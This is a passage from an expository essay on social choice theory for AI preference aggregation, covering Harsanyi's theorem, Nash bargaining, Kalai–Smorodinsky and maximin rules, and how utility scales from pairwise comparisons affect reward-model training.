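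Harsanyi replied in 1975 that artificial lotteries add nothing, because the accidents of birth and life have already given everyone a chance. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If random allocation had moral value, perhaps a government should use genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random, but few would think that an improvement.

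Another objection is that the original argument for tossing a coin still applies after the toss. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, the government again faces the choice between giving her the good and tossing a coin. By the original argument it should toss again, and so on without end, so it would never hand over the good.

Epstein and Segal answer that the government should take the first toss into account, because Bob has had his chance and his claim is no longer equal to Alice's. Their example has two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The unit of health gives a utility of 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money gives 2, and two units give 3. Social welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7.

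Once the coin has landed, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, for a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would change the utilities to 10 and 3 and raise the product to 30, so a government that applied the same formula again would abandon its plan. But if it had intended to do this from the start, each person's expected utility would have been 6.5 instead of 7. To keep to the plan, the government must replace the product $u_1u_2$ with $u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2$, where person 1 is the winner. The coefficients 12 and 2 are what the loser and the winner would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Under this formula the plan scores 172, compared with 156 for the change.

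A concern for fair chances can be consistent, but only if the decision-maker keeps counting possibilities that never came about. Someone who thinks only future possibilities should matter, and who also wants to stick to plans, has to accept the independence axiom. Diamond and Harsanyi seem to disagree mainly about whether possibilities that never came about should count. This is hard to settle by argument, though most people seem to think that someone who loses a fair draw has been treated better than someone who never had a chance.

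Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker requirements, both about pairs of lotteries that are equally good for society. First, a one-third chance of one lottery and a two-thirds chance of the other must be as good as the reverse, and likewise for other probabilities. Second, if some people prefer one lottery while others prefer the other, an even coin toss between them must be better than either. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these requirements imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is the square of average utility minus a multiple of the variance. For two people with equal weights and positive utilities, another example is the product of their utilities, which is the formula for Nash welfare with the disagreement point at zero.

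### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rank outcomes correctly for each person, but so does any increasing transformation of them. The axioms don't guarantee that equal differences in utility are equal differences in how well someone's life goes.

Suppose, for example, that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Raising a badly-off person's welfare from 0.04 to 0.09 then increases their utility by 0.1, the same as raising a well-off person's welfare from 0.64 to 0.81, even though the second gain in welfare is more than three times as large. Adding utilities would therefore give priority to the badly off, and in terms of welfare the rule would be the power mean with exponent ½. So someone who wants to favour the worst-off to some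 degree could accept all of Harsanyi's axioms.

Sen presented his view in 1976 through an imaginary dialogue, in which one speaker explains that the welfare numbers come from introspection and need not match anyone's observed choices. Harsanyi found this baffling. He wrote in 1977 that if Sen agreed that social policy should maximise a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare was an elaborate "camouflage operation".

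Greaves mostly sides with Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no numerical scale precise enough to settle whether one improvement in a person's life was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed such a scale, on which the additive formula follows, and there was no other exact quantity for him to confuse it with. But she accepts a different criticism: even if the scale is right for each person separately, the theorem yields only a weighted sum of welfare, and the weights need not be equal.

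A developer still has to choose a scale for the utilities, and the choice affects which response wins, even if Greaves is right about the meaning of "utilitarianism". The utilities that developers estimate from comparisons are generally not Harsanyi's, because annotators compare definite responses rather than lotteries. Aouad and colleagues, who cite the theorem to justify adding up users' utilities, acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote. A Bradley–Terry utility measures how consistently somebody picks one response over another, which may not match the gambles they would accept or how much they benefit.

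### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's premises also assume that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. The theorem no longer holds when people differ in both their beliefs and their values. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that, in that case, a social ranking generally cannot both maximise expected utility under some set of beliefs and respect every unanimous preference.

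*Servant of Many Masters*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an equal split, which gives each of them 20.

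No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights after seeing the cake can do as well for both Alice and Bob. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is below one third, Bob does. Between those weights, they share it. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 after rescaling, so she gets the whole cake.

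In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet, and the robot gives more weight to the winner's preferences. After three independent observations that Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight would be 729 times his. Such a policy makes sense for the cases Critch and Russell have in mind, such as companies or nations deciding whether to share an AI system or build their own. Each will join only if it expects to do well, judging by its own beliefs, and if they don't share, the result could be an arms race.

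It makes much less sense for annotators. Alice and Bob both like the bet, but for incompatible reasons, and at most one of them is right about the probabilities. To an observer who thinks red and green equally likely, the bet gives each of them an expected utility of 15, less than the 20 from sharing. Many theorists therefore weaken the Pareto condition when beliefs differ. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's utilities with a single set of probabilities, such as the best available to the AI system, which restores Harsanyi's result.

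For chatbot training, this would mean separating what annotators want from what they believe. If someone prefers an answer that recommends a useless remedy because they think the remedy works, adding their preference to the total gives weight to a mistake. Pairwise comparisons do not show whether annotators disagree because they want different things or because they believe different things.

### When people value the future differently

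A similar problem arises when people discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates it with an agent that combines two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value per day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals, as seen from the first day.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
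| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. If it chooses this way every day, it never starts work, which is the worst plan.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. For some combinations of individual preferences, no social ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's premises, give every individual some influence, and rank tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow, because it would need to have the same discount rate as each individual. The agent can avoid the problem by keeping track of the past. On the second day it should weight play by 0.5 and work by 0.9, as it did when it made the plan. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and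 another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so it starts work.

The solution is unattractive when the objectives belong to different people, because the less patient person's weight shrinks each day relative to the other's, until that person hardly counts. Pitis discusses giving up some consistency over time in exchange for fairness between generations. This matters little for a model that answers a single question, but it could matter for an agent that works for a family or an institution over many years.

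### What if the premises are only nearly true?

In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) studies what happens when the Pareto premise holds only approximately. Suppose that whenever everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the social utility of $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of $y$. Nascimento proves that social utility is then within $\varepsilon/2$ of a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant. The converse also holds, so the size of the violations measures how far a ranking is from being utilitarian.

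This is partly reassuring, but in the three-response example A leads B by only 0.02 in the weighted sum. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the social utility of each response could be off by 0.025, which is enough to put B ahead. The proof shows that small departures from unanimity weaken the theorem's conclusion only slightly, but it still assumes that both individuals and the social ranking follow expected utility, so it does not address Diamond's objection to independence.

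### How alignment researchers use the theorem

Alignment researchers other than Aouad and colleagues have also used Harsanyi's result to argue for combining preferences by addition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs their argument from three premises, which are that an advanced AI system should satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that people satisfy them too, and that the system should respect unanimous preferences. It follows that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject these premises and also the project of maximising humanity's combined preferences.

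One objection is that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to what people want for themselves, while annotators are often judging how well an answer meets a standard, as when they mark the less harmful of two answers. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their summed answers might measure enjoyment, but they leave out the claims of the copyright holders, to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving a veto. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their average judgement of harm will not avoid it. It may be better to ask the people it harms most, because they know more about it.

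This objection seems right about much of the data, but it doesn't refute the theorem. A utilitarian could agree that a veto or a panel of affected people produces better results than adding up raw judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves separate the rule a system uses from the standard by which we judge its results.

A deeper objection is to completeness. People may find two options incomparable even for themselves, such as two careers that serve different values, and comparing gains between people is harder still. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also argues against completeness, starting from philosophers' proofs that no complete ranking of possible populations, which may differ in size and welfare, can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling. Eckersley infers that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about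 people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Their objectives could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or express only partial confidence that one is better.

Harsanyi's proof requires a complete social ranking, but a model still has to output something when the ranking is incomplete. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a human or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. Asking a human about difficult cases is sensible for a medical system that makes a few important decisions, but less practical for a chatbot that must respond immediately to millions of people. The chatbot can sometimes set out both sides and let the user decide.

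The remaining objections are practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare an AI system that maximises everyone's preferences to a central planner. Such a system would need impossible amounts of information and computation, no developer would have an incentive to build it, and whoever built it would gain enormous power. These are strong reasons not to put one system in charge of the world, but they hardly apply to using a weighted sum to train a reward model on a fixed set of prompts, which is a much smaller task.

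Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate standards suited to its role, rather than have their preferences added together. Developers could ask what people would have agreed to if they cannot negotiate. No agreement is necessary for a system that has little effect on anyone but its owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses. That is plausible, but negotiators with conflicting interests can usually reach many different agreements, some much better for one side than for the other. One fairness test that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is that everyone should gain relative to a fair starting position, which is close to how Nash set up the bargaining problem.

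## How do Nash bargaining and maximin choose, and how far do they differ from a weighted sum?

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asks what two negotiators should expect to get when many agreements would benefit both. His examples include two nations that trade and an employer who negotiates with a union. Neither side can affect the other without the other's consent. An agreement may be a lottery, and each side has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. If they fail to agree, both stay at the disagreement point, which Nash sets at zero on each side's utility scale.

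In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Of all possible swaps, this one has the highest product of gains, 60, but not the highest sum. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at only 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

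### Why a product?

Nash did not start from the product. He derived it from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

1. No other possible agreement is better for both people.
2. Changing the unit of one person's utility does not change the agreement.
3. If the possible gains are the same for both people, so that swapping their names would make no difference, both gain equally.
4. If some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

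Economists usually call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers "contraction independence", because the usual name presumes that the lost options were irrelevant. The condition differs from the independence axiom for lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem.

The proof is short. Find the agreement with the largest product of gains, and choose units so that each person gains exactly 1 from it. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with gains of $1+a$ and $1+b$, where $a+b>0$. The two people could agree to a lottery that gives this agreement with a small probability $t$ and the original one otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be

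$$(1+ta)(1+tb) = 1 + t(a+b) + t^2ab$$

For small enough $t$ this is more than 1, which contradicts the assumption that 1 was the largest product.

All the original agreements fit inside a larger, symmetric problem in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By symmetry, both people must gain equally in this larger problem, and since no other agreement may be better for both, each must gain 1. By contraction independence, removing the extra agreements doesn't change the choice. Changing back to the original units multiplies every product of gains by the same number, so the chosen agreement still has the largest product.

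Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, extends the proof to any number of people. Without the symmetry condition, the result is a product in which each person's gain is raised to a fixed power, which Vartiainen interprets as bargaining strength. The product can also reflect population shares while keeping symmetry. If 100 annotators bargain as equals, 80 with one set of utilities and 20 with another, the product contains the majority's gain 80 times and the minority's 20 times. Its hundredth root is the weighted Nash welfare with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

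### Replacing one condition

Most criticism of Nash's theorem concerns contraction independence. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura (2025) quote Thomson, who had asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a person if the options that disappear all favoured that person. In the example with three responses, suppose the developer rules out A, which is the majority's favourite and the response the minority likes least. Weighted Nash welfare still picks B.

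Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace the axiom of contraction independence with individual monotonicity. As Vartiainen states it, nobody should end up with less if the set of possible agreements grows and everyone's best possible gain stays the same.

Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two equally large groups value three responses at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Nash's solution is the third. If a response worth (1, 0.7) is added, each group's best possible value is still 1, but the new response has the highest product. The second group therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.7, even though the options have only improved. This isn't obviously unfair, since the first group gains five times what the second loses.

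The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the case just described, it mixes the new response with the second group's favourite, and both groups rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the running example, the best possible gains are 1.0 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. Under this solution, the model answers B about 68% of the time and C the rest, which gives the majority 0.773 and the minority 0.464, or 77% of the best possible gain for each. If the developer rules out A, the majority's best possible gain falls to 0.9, and the share of C rises from 32% to 43%.

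*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule can satisfy both conditions together with the other standard ones. For training a model, contraction independence seems the better one to keep. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy never answers A, yet it changes when A is removed from the list of candidates. A language model can produce almost any text, so any list of candidates is partly arbitrary, and a developer could help one group by adding a response that the group loves but the model will never give. The solution also ignores population shares, because every member of a group gets the same fraction, so a group of one person counts as much as a group of a million.

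### Maximin and leximin

Maximin compares the groups' values directly, not as fractions of what they could have had. Vartiainen derives a close relative, the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain and makes it as large as possible. This solution follows from an even stronger form of monotonicity, under which nobody may lose when the options grow, even if somebody else's best possible gain has risen. But the result now depends on the units of each person's utility, so Vartiainen finds the rule hard to justify as a description of how people behave.

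In the running example, Nash bargaining and maximin both choose the mixture of B and C that is worth 0.567 to each group. They can differ when one group is better off than the other under every efficient policy.

Maximin alone can choose a response that is worse for one group and better for none. It ranks a response worth 0.4 to both groups equally with one worth 0.4 to one group and 0.9 to the other, because the lowest value is the same. The usual refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it would choose the second response.

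The best-known defender of such a rule is Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their own talents or place in society would judge institutions by how the least advantaged fare. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that no sensible person makes decisions that way. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that you must fly to. Because the plane might crash, under maximin you would have to stay in New York however small the risk, and for the same reason you could never cross a street.

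Rawls thought that people who know nothing about their own position have no basis for assigning probabilities. Harsanyi answered that they cannot avoid doing so, because their choices imply probabilities. Someone who chooses between winning $100 if a candidate is elected and winning $100 if the candidate loses has in effect judged which is more likely. Someone who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and Harsanyi saw no reason for them to believe they would be.

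Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a moral rule. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says maximin requires giving the drug to B, who is worse off, even though it would help A far more. In another example, a society must spend its spare resources either on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or on training that would barely help a person with a severe intellectual disability. Maximin again requires choosing the smaller benefit, no matter how many mathematicians would lose their education.

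Maximin's choice in the antibiotic case depends on what we compare. Suppose the drug would give A another 40 years or B another six months, and the untreated patient dies at once. If we count only the years each patient has left, one patient gets zero either way, so maximin is indifferent and leximin treats A. Harsanyi concludes that maximin would treat B because he counts B as worse off from the start, due to the cancer.

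Suppose the doctor may draw lots and we compare expected years. Under the sum, the doctor always treats A. Under maximin, the doctor treats A with probability 1/81, which gives each patient an expected gain of about half a year. Under Nash bargaining, the doctor tosses a fair coin, because $40p \times 0.5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of treating A, is largest at $p = 1/2$. This would be true whatever the two benefits were, since multiplying one patient's gains by a constant doesn't change the best $p$. Most people would probably find even the coin toss hard to defend when one patient stands to gain eighty times as much as the other.

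Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. The Chicago example does not apply to this version. Rawls also replied that maximin is meant for large social arrangements, not for a doctor choosing which patient to treat. Harsanyi found this "singularly inept", because a health service has to decide whether to prioritize hundreds of thousands of patients by how much they would benefit or by how sick they are. He asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

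Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is about what each set-up represents, rather than about decision theory. Rawls's represents people as autonomous parties who owe each other terms that all can accept, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everybody's good. This seems right, and it explains why examples did so little to settle the dispute.

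Rawls's case for maximin does not easily extend to training a chatbot, because the least advantaged people in his theory are those with the worst prospects in life. The worst-off group under a maximin reward is the one that likes the model's answers least, and its members could be rich. Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in problems such as setting income tax, where it requires less detailed comparisons between people than a sum does. He thought the two approaches would usually lead to much the same policies.

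### Each rule as a weighted sum

Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, whichever rule selected it. We can draw a line through that policy's point so that the whole triangle of reachable values lies on or below the line, and its slope gives the weights.

If the policy can't randomise, a weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal response. Suppose three responses are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two groups. None of them is better than another for both groups, so all three are Pareto optimal. But no weights select the third. With weights that sum to 1, it always scores 0.4, while the favourite of the group with the larger weight scores at least 0.5. If the policy can toss a coin between the first two responses, both groups can get 0.5 on average, and the third response is no longer Pareto optimal.

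The rules therefore differ in how they set the weights. Harsanyi's weights are fixed before anyone looks at the options. Nash welfare sets them according to how well each group does under the chosen policy. To see how, take the logarithm of Nash welfare, which turns the product into a sum without changing which policy is best:

$$\sum_g w_g \log\big(V_g(\pi)-d_g\big)$$

Here $d_g$ is group $g$'s value at the disagreement point. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Mixing in a little of any other policy $\pi$ cannot raise this total, so the rate of change in that direction must be zero or negative:

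$$\sum_g \frac{w_g}{V_g(\pi^*)-d_g}\,\big(V_g(\pi)-V_g(\pi^*)\big) \le 0$$

This inequality also states that $\pi^*$ maximises a weighted sum, with the weights

$$a_g = \frac{w_g}{V_g(\pi^*)-d_g}$$

In Nash bargaining, each group's effective weight is its population share divided by its gain. If two groups are the same size but one has gained half as much as the other, an extra unit of utility for that group counts twice as much.

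Under B, the majority's weight is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and the minority's is 0.2/0.4, or 0.50. Rescaled to sum to one, the minority's weight is 0.36, compared with its population share of 0.20. A weighted sum with the rescaled weights scores A at 0.68, B at 0.72 and C at 0.54. Bill and Jack's swap works the same way. Bill gained 12 and Jack gained 5, so a unit for Jack counts 2.4 times as much as a unit for Bill. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Jack gets it because his 1 counts as 2.4. Bill keeps his box, which is worth 4 to him and also 1 to Jack.

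Developers can't calculate these weights in advance, because the weights depend on the policy they are used to choose. Guessing the weights and then correcting them may not work either. Under A, the minority has gained so little that its effective weight is 0.71, and the best policy for those weights is C. Under C, the minority's weight falls to 0.17, and the best policy is A again. A developer who retrained the model fully after each update would alternate between A and C without ever reaching B.

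Small steps avoid this. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) describe the standard procedure for finding Nash's solution. Each step combines the directions the parties prefer, weighting each direction by one over that party's current gain, so parties that have gained less have more influence over the next step.

Maximin's weights come from the trade-off between B and C. Moving from B to C takes 0.4 from the majority and gives the minority 0.2. A mixture of B and C can maximise a weighted sum only if B and C score equally on it, so the minority's weight must be twice the majority's, or two thirds. But at that weight every mixture of B and C also ties, so the weights alone do not determine how often to answer C, which under maximin is five times in six. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy has the same weights but answers B more often than C.

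| Rule | Chosen policy | Majority's value | Minority's value | Minority's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Weighted Nash welfare | B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | B 68%, C 32% | 0.773 | 0.464 | 0.67 |
| Maximin | B 17%, C 83% | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.67 |

Part of the gap between the second and third rows comes from population shares. With equal weights for the two groups, Nash welfare selects C with probability 1/8 and B otherwise, and its effective weight for the minority is also two thirds.

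Two thirds is moderate compared with the absolute priority that Harsanyi complained about. Maximin produces this figure because the minority's utility reaches the majority's before the policy reaches C. If C were worth only 0.45 to the minority, the minority would be worse off than the majority under both B and C, and the maximin policy would always answer C. The majority would lose 0.4 for the minority to gain 0.05. A weighted sum would choose C in that case only if the minority's weight were at least eight ninths.

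### Expected values or single answers?

Zhong and colleagues use an example to argue for keeping groups separate. Half the population values three responses, X, Y and Z, at 1, ½ and 0. The other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each response has an average utility of ½, so the weighted sum scores them equally, and pooled comparisons cannot distinguish them either. The product of the two groups' utilities is ¼ for Y and 0 for X and Z, so Nash welfare selects Y, the compromise, as does maximin.

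This holds only if the policy must pick one response. A coin toss between X and Z gives both groups an expected value of ½, the same as Y does, so it ties with Y under both Nash welfare and maximin. Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies in this part of their work, which rules out the coin toss. But they define a group's value as an average over prompts, so a deterministic policy can also tie with Y. If many prompts have this structure, a policy that answers X to half of them and Z to the other half gives both groups ½.

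The KL penalty does not raise the probability of the compromise here. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, both groups already have an expected value of ½, the highest equal value available, so training on the Nash welfare of expected values would leave the model unchanged.

To favour Y, a developer has to calculate the product for each answer before averaging. The coin toss then has an average product of 0 and Y has ¼. This method may be what people mean when they say a model should find common ground, since it rules out giving half the people a worthless answer. But it can also select a policy that everybody expects to be worse. If Y were worth 0.45 to both groups, each would do better on average under the coin toss, but the rule would still select Y.

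Nash's own theory supports using expected values rather than scoring each answer separately. He notes that a fair bargain may be an agreement to decide by chance who benefits. This is hard to dispute with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because they already include people's dislike of gambling, and scoring each answer separately would count it twice. Utilities estimated from comparisons contain little information about how people view gambles, so a developer who uses them has a better case for scoring answers separately.

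Averaging over prompts also makes Nash welfare's choice on one prompt depend on the groups' values on others. In the running example, suppose a second, equally common prompt has only one acceptable answer, worth 0.4 to the majority and 1.0 to the minority. If the model answers A to the first prompt, the groups' average values are 0.70 and 0.55. The minority's effective weight is now only 0.24, and Nash welfare selects A on the first prompt instead of B. Neither group's values for A or B have changed, but the minority's high value on the second prompt reduces its weight on the first.

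A weighted sum has no such links between prompts, because it can choose the best answer to each one separately. Whether the links are a defect depends on the topics. Bill would give up a ball to get a pen, and a group might accept a worse answer about sport in return for a better one about its religion. It is much harder to justify insulting a group in one conversation in return for good cooking advice in another. Applying the rule to each prompt separately prevents such trades, including those that would benefit everyone.

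### Do annotators bargain?

Nash bargaining gives each person a veto. In the version that Nakada and Nakamura study, the parties either agree unanimously or stay at the disagreement point. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) makes the connection to the veto explicit by showing that Nash's theorem still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point.

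Calling the result a bargain wrongly suggests that people consented to it. Annotators have no veto, and if they disagree, the developer trains the model anyway. Most of them never meet, and none can threaten to leave the others with nothing. The same is true of most of the public they are supposed to represent.

The theory also lets bargaining strength affect the outcome. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation, and later economists did the same with more realistic negotiations. Vartiainen describes one in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie that is worth less to them the longer they wait. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which the more patient person has more weight. If one person discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%,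 the first gets two thirds of the pie. Patience is a poor reason to give someone more influence over a chatbot, even though it may well explain who wins a pay dispute.

This derivation is weaker with three or more parties. Vartiainen shows that they could settle on any division, because each can expect punishment for departing from it. Nash's solution follows only if people ignore what happened earlier in the negotiation, or if those who accept an offer can take their share and leave.

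A defender of Nash bargaining could say that the developer acts as an arbitrator, proposing terms to people who cannot negotiate themselves. Vartiainen thinks contraction independence particularly suits an arbitrator, who should choose as consistently as a single rational person would. *Fair Bargains* disagrees and finds it hard to see the condition as a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. It quotes the economist Ken Binmore as saying that people who read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration misunderstand his motives, and that other bargaining solutions suit that purpose better. For language models, Vartiainen has the better argument, because a fair arbitrator should not be swayed by responses that the model will never give.

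Bargaining does fit the companies and nations that Critch and Russell had in mind, because they can refuse to share an AI system. Users of a commercial chatbot have a weaker kind of veto, since they can switch to a competitor. But Nash's rule gives more to people with better alternatives, because they have less to lose if bargaining fails, and these are often the people who need the least protection.

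The case for using Nash welfare with annotators is more convincing without the bargaining. Zhong and colleagues make such a case when they recommend it as a compromise between total welfare and concern for the worst-off group. Their argument rests on each group's effective weight, which is larger the less the group has gained. That can seem fair even if nobody negotiated. But someone still has to choose the starting point for measuring gains, because without a negotiation there is no breakdown outcome to use.

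## Which facts about utilities does each rule need, and can comparisons supply them?

Nash welfare needs a zero point because it compares ratios of gains, which are meaningless without one. A weighted sum does not need a zero, but one unit of utility must mean the same for every group. Maximin needs both a common unit and a common zero because applying it requires deciding which group is worse off.

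We can check this on the three-response example by changing the utilities. The majority values A, B and C at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the minority values them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Each rule picks a single response. None of the changes below affects how either group ranks responses or lotteries.

| Change to the utilities | Weighted sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
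| Double the minority's | B | B | B |
| Add 3 to everyone's | A | A | C |
| Add 1 to the minority's only | A | A | A |

Doubling the minority's utilities doubles its gain from moving from A to B. The weighted gain is now 0.12, which exceeds the majority's unchanged weighted loss of 0.08, so the weighted sum switches to B. Maximin also switches to B, from C, because B's minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while C's stays at 0.5. Nash welfare still chooses B, since doubling multiplies every response's score by the same factor.

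Adding 3 to everyone's numbers raises every weighted sum and every minimum by 3, so the choices under those two rules stay the same. But Nash welfare switches to A, because moving from A to B used to quadruple the minority's value and now raises it only from 3.1 to 3.4, which is too little to outweigh the majority's loss. Adding 1 to the minority's numbers alone makes the minority look better off than the majority under every response, so maximin picks whichever response is best for the majority.

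The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts the utility comparisons a rule may need into comparisons of units, levels and zeros. Maximin needs only comparable levels when it picks among definite outcomes, so applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities leaves its choice unchanged. Power means with exponents between 0 and 1 need more information, namely a common unit and a fixed zero.

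Some such information is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four conditions at once: handle every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank any two options using only people's views of those two. Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds when utilities record how strongly each person prefers things, if those utilities can't be compared between people. The result doesn't rule out Nash welfare, which fails the last condition because its ranking of two responses also depends on the disagreement point.

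### What comparisons leave open

Liu and colleagues point out that developers have to impose a zero because comparisons determine only differences between utilities. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ between groups and between prompts. Adding 3 to the original numbers doesn't change the choices they predict, but maximizing Nash welfare selects B with one set of numbers and A with the other.

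Zhong and colleagues' method multiplies the parties' values, so it needs positive rewards. To ensure this, they add a constant $C_0$ to every reward. The constant cancels out of every comparison, but they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies.

Adding a large constant to the rewards makes all the gains nearly equal, so the groups' effective weights approach their population shares and Nash welfare approaches a weighted sum. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1 before the constant is added, a constant of 2 puts them between 1 and 3, and no person can count for more than three times as much as another. With a constant of 10, the limit is 1.22 times. In the running example, a policy that may randomise stays at B for constants up to 1.1, then mixes A and B, and always answers A once the constant reaches 2.6. Adding a constant for mathematical convenience can therefore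 remove most of the protection that developers chose Nash welfare to provide.

Comparisons supply a unit that measures how consistently an annotator chooses, rather than how much they care. A gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of picking the favourite. Suppose two annotators care equally about getting short answers. One reads carefully and picks the shorter answer 95% of the time, while the other is in a hurry and picks it 73% of the time. Their estimated gaps are 3 and 1, so a weighted sum gives the careful annotator three times as much influence. For someone who always picks the shorter answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite unless training limits the size of scores.

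How consistently annotators choose also affects pooled training. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average than the first, 5 against 4.5, but DPO ranks the first higher. If everyone chooses less consistently, as though all the gaps between values were half as large, DPO puts these two responses in the right order.

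Asking annotators to choose between lotteries would avoid this confusion, because it would measure the utilities used in Harsanyi's theorem. It would not show whether one person's unit of utility is as large as another's. Ratings do not show this either, since some people are tougher graders than others.

### Choosing a common scale

Economists often use money as the unit, but people with more money can offer more for the same benefit, and using another scale can reverse a decision. Peitler and Schlag imagine a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35, and a regulator who could make it charge everyone $30. Economists would measure the effect by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. The single price raises the adults' surplus by $18,750 and lowers the students' by $7,500, so it looks better in dollars.

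We can instead measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would get if the price equaled production cost, which is zero here. Moving from separate prices to a single price lowers the students' share from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' share from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices now look better.

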